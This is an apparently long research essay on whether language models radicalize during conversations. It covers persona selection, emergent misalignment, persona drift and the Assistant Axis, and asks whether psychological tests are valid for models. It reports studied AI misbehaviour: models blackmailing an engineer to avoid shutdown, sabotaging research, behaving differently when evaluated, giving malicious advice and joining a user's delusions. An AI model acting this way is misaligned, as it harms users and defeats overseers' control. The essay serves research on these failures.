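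The stories often begin with an illness, drug use, money trouble or a long-standing distrust of doctors. A trigger follows, such as the COVID-19 lockdowns, the 2020 American election, a religious community or YouTube recommendations. The person then spends hours online, becomes hostile, talks of a coming reckoning and loses friends and family. The researchers grouped these stories into six types and wrote a composite story for each. In one, a schoolteacher loses his job over his posts, moves in with his parents and tries to fight the friends who confront him. In another, a woman's interest in alternative medicine grows into a belief that vaccines are a tool of genocide.

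Unlike the staircase, most of these stories end in estrangement, and only a few come near political violence. Their order is also less certain than it looks in the study's diagram, because the researchers assigned 198 topics to the three phases by hand, and a line between two topics means only that they occurred in the same post.

The narrator in these posts is the convert's daughter, husband or friend. A model trained on them would become good at writing as a worried relative or friend, and would learn mostly how converts appear to others. Scholars' theories also describe converts in the third person. For either kind of text to produce a chatbot that speaks as a convert, the model has to turn a description of a person into that person's speech.

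### From a description to a character

Language models can learn to behave in a certain way from descriptions of that behaviour, at least in simple cases. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Hua and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2025 by training a model on documents that described it as adding a certain kind of annotation to its code only when it was being evaluated. After this training, the model added the annotations when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

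These experiments support the part of the contamination explanation that seems hardest to believe, that a model can act on a description it was trained on. But they were much easier cases than radicalization, because the training repeated one simple fact about one named character and the researchers told the model which character to be. Nobody tells a chatbot to be a person on the second floor of Moghaddam's staircase, so the conversation would have to imply that role.

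In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how a model might work out from such hints which character it should write. All three are researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They start from the point that predicting human text well requires modelling the people in it. To continue a story in which a woman asks for a reference from a colleague who secretly wants the same job, a model has to track what both of them want. Pretraining therefore gives the model a wide range of personas. Post-training then makes some versions of the assistant's character more probable and others less so, and every training example is evidence about which version is speaking.

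The formal statement of the persona selection model describes this updating in words, and Bayes' rule expresses the same idea:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

Here c is a possible character, x is the prompt and y is the reply in the training example. P(c) is the probability of the character before the example, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that the character would give that reply. A character becomes more probable if it was more likely than its rivals to give the reply. The rule is only an approximation. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong, given the evidence, to say that further training only updates probabilities in this way.

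Their main example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned a finished model, or trained it further, on a small set of answers to programming requests. The code in these answers had security flaws that the user had not asked for. Afterwards the model also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans.

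Some invented numbers show how this could follow from the rule. Suppose the assistant is at first 99% likely to be an honest programmer, who writes insecure code 5% of the time, and 1% likely to be a saboteur, who writes it 50% of the time. Each example of insecure code then multiplies the odds of the saboteur by ten, so the saboteur's probability rises to about 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. The saboteur's other unpleasant traits now appear in conversations that have nothing to do with programming.

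By the same rule, the effect should disappear when an honest programmer would also write the insecure code, for example because the user wants it for teaching a security course. The answer is then about equally likely from either character, so the odds between them stay roughly the same. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that when Betley's team ran this control, the broad misalignment largely vanished although the code was the same.

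In a related experiment, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were in the 19th century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. It is very unlikely that any document said that people who use old bird names believe there are 38 states. The model had learned from many separate texts what writers of that period have in common, and fine-tuning on a few bird names was enough to make it reproduce their other traits.

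### Traits that arrive together and steps that arrive in order

A model could make the same inference during a conversation, because the user's messages and the model's earlier replies are also evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues expect information in the context to shift the assistant's character further after training. A few bitter remarks about a corrupt elite may lead the model to write as a militant, much as bird names led a model to write as a Victorian.

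If models reproduce patterns from their training text, extremist speech should affect them differently from theories and narrated cases of radicalization. In a manifesto, a single writer expresses grievance, contempt for the enemy and approval of violence. A model trained on manifestos would learn that these traits go together, but not that people acquire them one after another. When the context suggested such a writer, all the traits should become more likely at about the same time, whereas a model following a narrated case should add them in sequence.

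Most of the agents' curves jump early, which is closer to what one would expect if a set of traits appeared together. This is weak evidence, because the agents may only have been copying or agreeing. But it suggests that manifestos and angry posts are at least as likely a source of the behaviour as Borum's bulletin, although the bulletin fits the transcript more closely.

Marks and colleagues also describe how a model could reproduce a sequence from narrated cases. The model may be continuing a whole story in which the assistant is a character. In their example, the plot resembles that of the television series *Breaking Bad*, and the assistant is sincerely helpful at first but later becomes corrupt. The assistant character would have no plan to change, and its initial traits would not predict the change, which would come from the usual plot of such stories. Similarly, a long conversation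 about a grievance could resemble the start of a familiar story about radicalization, which the model would then continue. Marks and colleagues offer this as a possibility and have no experiment that shows it happening.

### Paperclips and blackmail

Material borrowed from training text is easiest to recognise when it includes a detail that makes no sense in its new setting. Marks and colleagues began a response for Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished thought about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about the dangers of AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. The model gave the AI character the best-known secret goal from its training text.

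The example shows where the content came from when the model had to fill a gap. It does not show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers had already written the words "secret goal". The paperclips are good evidence that the model drew on its training text, since it would be unlikely to mention them unless it had read about them. The order of Borum's statements is much weaker evidence because any complaint might follow it.

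A comparable sign in radicalization would have to be equally arbitrary, like the changes of dress among Klausen's jihadists. If an agent that was growing more extreme about subsidies for electric cars wrote that it had changed how it dressed, that detail would most likely come from an account of religious radicalization. Researchers would have to look for such details in what the agents write, because rating scales don't record them.

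Anthropic has studied one case in which models may have acted out behaviour described in their training text. In earlier tests, models from several companies read fictional emails revealing that an engineer planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why*. The training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, other training might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. On this view, the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in science fiction often do.

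Two findings support the idea that descriptions in training text can shape a model's behaviour. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently attached good conduct to the character called Claude, and the model relied more on expectations from before that training for other characters. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on newly written documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about well-behaved AIs. The combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Models that recalled the documents more accurately also tended to score better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had not just memorised the text.

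This is good evidence that descriptions can change what a model does in situations the descriptions never mention. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because new stories about kind AIs could suppress the behaviour whatever its cause.

The case also differs from radicalization because the stories were about AIs, and the assistant is an AI. Texts on radicalization are about people, so they apply most directly to a model when it is writing as a person. Most of the experiments on extreme views gave the model a human persona, which made texts about people relevant from the first turn and may have produced more imitation than an ordinary conversation with a chatbot would.

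### Presence in the corpus and cause

A behaviour can be described in a model's training text and appear in its output without the first causing the second. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) came closer than most studies to tracing the connection. In four open models, the researchers identified patterns of internal activity linked to traits such as manipulation and mockery. Strengthening just one of these patterns made one well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then ran a million web documents through the models to find those that activated the patterns most. These came mainly from political blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters, and many were about villains, domination and people who do harm.

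If these villain documents were the source of the bad behaviour, more training on them might be expected to bring it out. Vetter and colleagues selected up to 1,000 for each of three models, turned them into questions and answers while keeping the human wording, and fine-tuned the models on them. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and about a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning on this synthetic text produced up to about 10% misaligned answers, most of them still coherent. Synthetic text based on randomly chosen documents had a smaller effect, producing about 4% in the model that had reached 10%. The subject matter therefore had some effect, but the form of the training text mattered a great deal.

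Human texts may still have contributed to the behaviour during pretraining, even though training on another thousand of them failed to produce it. The models had probably already read many similar documents, so the extra ones may have added nothing. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers did not teach a new character but connected an existing one to the role of the assistant. They also state that their tracing is a correlation. A document can strongly activate a pattern without having helped to create it, and the corpus they searched was a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. A direct test would add or remove such documents during pretraining, which was beyond their budget. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) controlled all the pretraining text in an artificial setting and found that the text's composition had little effect on how widely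 misalignment spread from an easy task, and more effect for a hard one.

For radicalization, researchers haven't shown even a correlation between training text and behaviour. The estimate for Dolma shows that models probably trained on extremist speech, but nobody has traced an agent's growing willingness to protest violently, or a chatbot's justification of violence, to any of those texts.

Researchers also dispute whether characters explain emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this explanation. Removing a pattern that existed before fine-tuning kept the share of misaligned answers at zero instead of 27.7%, and adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the share to as much as 45.4%. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model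 does not predict how coherent the new character will be or whether that character can account for everything the model does.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that fine-tuning on harmful examples switches a model to an evil character. They fine-tuned six models on various sets of such examples and asked them 822 questions. The closer a question was to the training examples, as measured inside the model before fine-tuning, the more harmful the answer was, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model that had simply taken on an evil character should have behaved badly regardless of that distance. When Li and colleagues instead told ordinary models to act evil, the average correlation was close to zero (−0.08), although it varied widely between models.

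This is a serious objection to using emergent misalignment as a model for radicalization, but a weaker one to the idea that a conversation can lead a model to adopt a character. A conversation changes only the context, so it is more like instructing a model to act evil than like fine-tuning it. In that comparison, the instructed models behaved more as one would expect from a model playing a part than the fine-tuned models did.

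### When a model works out how a convert would speak

A model trained without any accounts of radicalization might still use ordinary text about humiliation, loyalty and revenge to infer how a convert would speak, which would be more than repeating a description. The bird-name experiment makes this plausible, because the model in it also assembled a character from many separate texts.

The LessWrong essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for now but calls it incomplete. It argues that no training text contains a real superintelligent AI, so a model that became one would have to extrapolate, and the result would depend on how the model learns as well as on its training text. The convert requires far less extrapolation, but the same reasoning applies. In situations the text doesn't cover, the model's behaviour depends on how it generalizes,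 and it may not generalize as a person would.

The inference still rests on human text, as defenders of the contamination explanation can point out, but people depend on others in much the same way. A person who had never heard anyone talk about injustice, honour or revenge would be unlikely to radicalize in any form Moghaddam would recognise, yet few psychologists would conclude that people who radicalize are merely imitating. A model's dependence on human text therefore doesn't show that it copied its radical character from a description of radicalization.

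## How conversation alone can move a model

A chatbot's statements could become more extreme even if its training text contained no account of anyone radicalizing. The model draws each reply at random from the replies it considers probable, and that reply then joins the context for the next one. With u for the user's messages and r for the model's replies:

rₜ ~ p(r | u₁, r₁, …, uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, uₜ)

If a chatbot happens to call a politician corrupt, that reply becomes part of the text it continues. People who call a politician corrupt seldom praise him a minute later, so the chatbot becomes less likely to praise him in its next reply. The model only needs to have learned that speakers tend to be consistent, which it can learn from text on any subject.

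In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's earlier replies influence what it writes later. They took 2,973 finished conversations in which a simulated user had explained a task piece by piece, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with one as long as the original reply, so the gain did not come from shortening the context. Replacing a single reply usually changed nothing. The study shows that a model's own words affect its later answers, but it doesn't show that they make its opinions more extreme, because it used tasks such as coding, mathematics and summarising.

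Some behaviours also persist from one reply to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models series of related questions. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing the previous request, but about a third of the time after answering it. Earlier replies may not explain the whole gap, because neighbouring questions were similar by design and similar questions tend to get similar answers.

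In theory, if a model reasoned ideally and treated its own replies as evidence about which persona is speaking, those replies would make the probability of an extreme persona differ between conversations without changing the average. Suppose that probability starts at 10%, and the extreme persona would make a certain harsh remark half of the time, while the moderate one would make it 10% of the time. The model then makes the remark in 14% of conversations, and in those the extreme persona's probability rises to 36%. In the other 86% it falls to just under 6%, so the average is still 10%. For the average to rise, something else has to push in one direction, such as the other speaker's messages or a habit of agreeing with them.

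### A tipping point without stages

As an illustration, suppose the odds of an extreme persona are 1 to 99 at the start of a conversation and double with every turn. After n turns, the persona's probability is 2ⁿ ÷ (2ⁿ + 99).

| Turns | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 4% | 14% | 24% | 39% | 56% | 72% | 91% | 98% |

The probability changes little in the first few turns, triples between the fifth turn and the eighth, and can hardly rise further after the tenth. Every turn carries the same weight, and this pattern comes from converting odds into probabilities. An observer might still see a quiet phase, a tipping point and a plateau, and look for a cause at about the sixth turn.

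Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a curve of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled the context with up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. The probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Each further example added less than the one before, so they described the log odds after N examples as

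log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting value and γ and α are fitted to the data. Constant doubling is the special case in which α is zero. The model's actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 with predictions for settings left out of the fitting. The examples did not describe anyone changing, since they gave the same persona's answers from first to last.

The curves reported by Seckin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues mostly jumped early. The same arithmetic can produce this pattern if the opening messages carry a lot of evidence. A first message that multiplied the odds by 100 would raise the persona's probability from 1% to about 50%. But because this account fits both slow and sudden changes, neither gives it much support.

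### One-sided text and agreeable replies

The text a model reads during a conversation can change the beliefs it states. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 4's stated political beliefs shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side, and GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. In tasks where each choice of tool implied a belief, the models' choices changed in line with their stated beliefs. Texts that argue for a position seem to be enough to move a model, even if they don't describe people who came to hold it. Arguments for compromise could presumably also move a model in that direction.

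Sycophancy can also move a model during a conversation. Researchers usually trace it to post-training, which rewards the replies that raters prefer, and it tends to increase as a conversation continues. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), 6.99% of replies to medical questions were sycophantic in conversations of several turns, compared with 2.53% in single exchanges. Four of the five models showed this difference, and the fifth was rarely sycophantic in either setting. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they had shown they could answer correctly. All three agreed with a user's wrong opinion more often when the user expressed it over several rounds.

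Agreement alone can only bring a model up to the user's level. Suppose the user is at 6 on a ten-point scale of extremity and the model starts at 2. If the model closes half of the gap at every turn, it moves to 4, 5 and 5.5 but never passes 6. The pair escalates only if one of them goes beyond the other's position. If the model always goes one point beyond the user and the user adopts the model's position each time, they reach the top of the scale in a few exchanges.

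### Instructions that fade

Developers often give a chatbot its role and rules in a system prompt, text placed before the first message. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted from such instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One likely reason is that the instructions can get a smaller share of the network's attention as the conversation grows. For every new token, the network gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If the network spread them evenly, a 200-token instruction would get half the attention after 200 further tokens, 10% after 1,800 and 1% after 19,800.

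In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how a prompt's influence fades inside small open models. Xiang ran a model on two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and tracked the difference between the model's internal states in the two runs. After t tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to t^(−α). In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, so the difference after ten times as many tokens was only 20–28% as large. In untrained networks with random weights, the difference shrank in a similar way but more slowly.

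This is the clearest case of an independent mechanism, because a random network has learned nothing to imitate. But Xiang measured internal states, and a smaller difference there does not show that the model's opinions change. Training also matters. *DIAL* (2026) presents a method that makes a model follow an instruction by adjusting its internal state at every token, so the instruction does not depend on a distant prompt. Its effect still weakened over ten turns. A version trained with earlier conversation in the context kept a score of at least 1.33 throughout, while the original fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn.

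The effect of a fading instruction depends on what the instruction said. If a system prompt told the model to stay neutral, an angry user could sway the model more easily as the prompt's influence weakened. If the prompt told the model to play an extremist, the same weakening would make it milder. This may have happened to the GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents that gave up much of their assigned stance on electric cars. The default assistant character should fade less, because post-training stored it in the model's weights instead of in the context.

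### The Assistant Axis

A model can still move away from its default character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model has moved by using its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it writes. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) played 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and zealot. Five instructions for each role and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role, and another model helped to discard those that did not express the role. The average of the activations over a role's remaining replies was its position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

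The researchers then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main one ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was close to the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as

v = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average over all fully played roles)

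The position of a reply along this axis is a single number, which is high when the model resembles its default character.

Zealot was among the five roles least like the default assistant in Gemma and Llama, along with fool, hoarder and narcissist. In Qwen, the five were poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian and "eldritch". A model that leaves the assistant's character is therefore not necessarily becoming fanatical, even in Gemma and Llama.

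These dimensions seem to come largely from pretraining. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma's base model, the version before post-training, and found almost the same dimensions. The base model was processing replies that the post-trained version had written, so some of the match may come from the shared text. In a second test, which avoids this problem, they pushed two base models toward the assistant end and had them complete the phrase "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive work such as therapy and consulting more often, and religious purposes less often. Post-training appears to have built the assistant partly from helpful people in the pretraining text, and the zealot presumably comes from the same text.

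To find out what causes drift, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They drifted when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, asked them to write in a particular voice or revealed distress. The researchers did not test whether conversations about political grievances have the same effect.

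The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This counts against a simple account in which evidence builds up turn by turn. The model's position depended mostly on the latest message, although the earlier conversation had helped shape that message. In one case, Qwen began by playing a broker who traded on inside information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant's range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of its attempts.

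Models were more likely to give harmful replies the further they were from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, but the role they played also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the models gave more harmful replies as the demon.

Moving a model along the axis also changes its behaviour. Lu and colleagues did this by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it writes. When Qwen was told to be an economist and steered away from the assistant, it described being born in São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant made the models more resistant to instructions to play harmful characters. Llama, told to be an eco-extremist who promotes violence, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses. When steered toward the assistant, it suggested boycotts instead.

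Activation capping is a gentler version, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, ⟨h, v⟩ is their position on the axis (with v scaled to length 1) and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which brings the position back to 5. With the cap on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, harmful replies to persona-based prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In one conversation, Llama drifted slowly until it endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the conversation was replayed with capping, its reply identified the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

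Researchers can use capping on these open models because they have access to the activations. Restoring the model's original character this way removes much of the harm, which supports the idea that part of the drift is a change of character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that the difference between the assistant and role-play may depend partly on the mechanisms that separate the assistant from a story. That would fit the suggestion that a drifting chatbot is continuing a narrative.

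### Reminders

Users of closed models can try to counter drift with prompts alone. Leins, Haase and colleagues (*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, 2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns about the school day. Repeating the full persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. An instruction that named the behaviours to correct reduced it by 87%, but no intervention eliminated it. The limited effect of repetition suggests that dilution of the instructions may not be the whole problem, but the test is not decisive because each added message stayed in the context for only one reply.

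In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drift in real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied a session at several points and asked each copy unrelated questions, so that the questions could not affect the original session. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model that would normally deny having preferences might now answer "Python". After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. Across all 57 sessions, the size of the average shift depended heavily on which model did the scoring, and the scorers disagreed on its direction.

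The shift was usually present at the first checkpoint and did not grow. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. A short exchange of about 78 tokens, which included a reminder that the model was an AI assistant, returned nearly all the models to their usual manner. A person whose convictions had changed over many hours would be unlikely to return to the old ones after two short messages. The drift therefore looks more like a change of tone in response to the context than a growing conviction, though naming a favourite language is very different from adopting extremist views.

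### Where long exchanges settle

When models keep responding to each other's text, the exchange often settles into a recurring end state. This can happen even with simple tasks. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a model told to repeatedly paraphrase its own output ends up alternating between two versions. Such end states arise because the model's reply to the text recreates the conditions that produced that text.

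*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examined 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies moved toward a style and content characteristic of that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. In debates between different models, some had much more influence than others. Claude Haiku changed little and led its partners to comment on the conversation itself, as it does, while GPT-4.1 nano adapted readily to its partners.

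These end states were not generally extreme. Copies of the same model without an assigned side settled at their own level of support for a proposal and did not keep moving toward an extreme. Grok 4.1 settled more in favour and Claude Haiku slightly against. In debates between different models with assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward the middle. Grok kept its strong stance, and GPT sometimes came to favour the proposal it was supposed to oppose. Repeated conversation can therefore stop escalation as well as cause it, depending on where the model's end state lies.

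Anthropic reported in 2025 that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic, nearly wordless exchanges, which it called a "spiritual bliss" state. Each copy may have responded to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. The training text contained plenty of mysticism, and the spiritual language surely came from human writing, but there was probably no account of two chatbots going through these phases. If so, models can go through a regular sequence without having a description of it to copy.

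### One history, opposite effects

Models also respond differently to the same conversation. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) created a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing Lee, a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. GPT-5 Instant gradually joined in the delusion. The researchers then gave five models either no history, the first 50 turns or the whole conversation, presenting GPT-5 Instant's replies as the tested model's own. They followed this with new messages from Lee, for example about stopping his medication, and human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

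GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 without the conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08, while Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 without any history. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude's rose from 1.96 to 2.79 before falling to 2.47. Both models treated the earlier conversation as a sign that Lee was ill, and GPT-5.2 apologised for replies it had not written.

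The failures also show how agreement can turn into escalation. GPT-4o mostly accepted Lee's premises, while Grok and Gemini often added new delusional content. Gemini urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but on the grounds that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. The raters scored only one answer per combination of model, message and history, and the models had not produced the history themselves, but the contrast between models is too large to put down to the context alone. The same text made some models more likely to go along with Lee's delusions and others more likely to respond with concern and try to help him, and post-training probably made much of the difference.

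### Shape and content

In the example with the doubling odds, the arithmetic determines when the extreme persona takes over, but not what that persona believes. A pirate persona that started at odds of 1 to 99 would follow the same curve. A language model gets the enemies, grievances and arguments for violence that make a persona a zealot mainly from its training text and the user's messages.

The contamination explanation and the effects of conversation may therefore be complementary, with conversation shaping how the change unfolds and training text supplying its content. A corpus with no accounts of radicalization would still contain manifestos and sermons, so a conversation could lead a model to write like a zealot, whether gradually or suddenly.

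Neither of these would explain Borum's order, since a persona's traits should become more probable together rather than one after another. If a model kept moving from complaint to accusation to hatred when the user's messages did not, and the way complaints normally develop could not explain it, the accounts of radicalization in its training text would be the obvious place to look for the cause.

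## What human psychological tests measure in a model

Much of the evidence that a model's views have become more extreme comes from its answers to the kinds of questions psychologists ask people. Seckin and colleagues, for example, counted a target as more radical when it became more willing to join a protest that might turn violent. It is much harder to say what such a rating measures than to record it.

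When a person says they would join a violent protest, a researcher treats the answer as a sign of intention. That interpretation needs evidence beyond the answer itself. People who say yes might turn up at violent protests more often over the following year than people who say no. They might also give the same answer a month later, or be more willing to give money to a militant group. For radical views this evidence is fairly weak, since very few people who hold them ever act. But researchers can at least look for it, because they can compare a person's answer with what that person does after the interview.

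Such evidence bears on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait or process that its users say it measures. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists five kinds of evidence for it. Applied to the protest question, they are:

- Content: whether the questions cover the whole trait. One question about one protest covers very little of radicalization.
- Response process: whether people reach their answers in the way the interpretation assumes, here by considering what they would actually do.
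- Internal structure: whether answers to related questions vary together, as they should if one intention lies behind them.
- Relations to other variables: whether the answers predict other things, such as attendance at protests.
- Consequences: what follows when somebody uses the scores, for example to decide whom the police should watch.

Lin stresses that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, so evidence collected from people does not establish validity for a new kind of respondent. Under the strict requirement for validity that Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004, the respondent must have the attribute, and differences in the attribute must cause the differences in the score. A model could fail this requirement because it has nothing that works like an intention to protest, or because it has something like one that does not affect its rating.

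Lin calls the framework "dual" because an experiment has to show both that its measure is valid and that the manipulation caused the change. Seckin and colleagues used the same ratings to measure radicalization and to show that the influencer had caused it. If the ratings do not measure radicalization, even a perfectly controlled experiment shows only that the influencer raised the ratings.

The model in that experiment had no protest to attend, but researchers could still test whether a model's answers predict its conduct. They could put copies of the model in a simulated town, give them the chance to riot, and check whether the copies that had answered yes rioted more often. They might find no link, as in the virtual town of Abdurahman and colleagues, where hateful language did not predict hostile acts. Even if the answers did predict rioting, they would reveal less than a person's answers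 would, because the link might hold only while the same text stayed in the model's context.

### Questions the model has seen before

The questionnaire may already be in the model's training data. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for signs of this, using four popular questionnaires, on personality, values, moral foundations and the "dark" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The models had to write out an item from its number alone, fill in a missing keyword, name the trait an item measures, give the score for each possible answer, and choose the answer that would produce a given score.

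| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out the item (similarity to the real one) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32, for a definition of the trait |
| Filling in the keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | none |
| Naming the trait (accuracy score, at most 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2, for guessing among five traits |
| Scoring the answers (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60, for guessing on a five-point scale |
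| Hitting a given score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73, for guessing on a five-point scale |

Most models recalled the items poorly. On average, their attempts were no closer to the real item than a general definition of the trait was. Han and colleagues report strong contamination for the values questionnaire, but its average similarity was 0.37, below the 0.41 for definitions of the values. GPT-5, however, recovered about four fifths of the keywords, so it must have learned at least some of the items.

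The models were much better at identifying what the items measure and how to score them, but this doesn't require having memorised them. Anyone who understands the word "reserved" can tell that an item about being reserved concerns extraversion, and that agreement should lower the score. Similarly, a model can identify the extreme answer to a question about violence, such as the protest question, without having memorised a radicalization scale.

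Models can also use this knowledge to produce a particular score when researchers ask for one. Han and colleagues leave the question of whether models adjust their answers without being asked to later work. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* offers some evidence that they do. It compares four models' answers to recognisable and unrecognisable versions of a health questionnaire. On a test of problem drinking, the o1 models scored in the hazardous range when they could not recognise the test and lower when they could. The GPT-4o models' scores on that test hardly changed or rose, but their mental health scores changed a lot. Recognition seems to change a model's answers, but the effect differs between models and tests, so no single correction would undo it.

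### Wording and the order of answers

An intention should stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *R.U.Psycho?* with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward a single person. They asked 15 models whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, then whether they would divert it themselves, and then presented the same decision as a story about an aircraft. Each model gave 750 answers. The table shows the percentage of answers in favour of diverting for seven of the models.

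| Model | Permissible | Would divert the trolley | Would divert the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 100 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 | 89.6 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 100 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8 | 30.4 | 100 |

Schelb and colleagues count only the first two models as consistent. Some of the gaps between judging and acting would be normal in people, who can think an act permissible and still be unwilling to do it. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers are odder, because it always diverted the trolley but mostly called this impermissible. The aircraft story is a cleaner test because it changes only the setting, and it halved the share of Qwen 2.5 72B's answers in favour of acting. The models had surely read about trolleys, so they may have memorised an answer that did not carry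 over to aircraft, but sensitivity to wording alone would produce the same result. Schelb and colleagues did not test people on the three versions, and all their models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may be more consistent.

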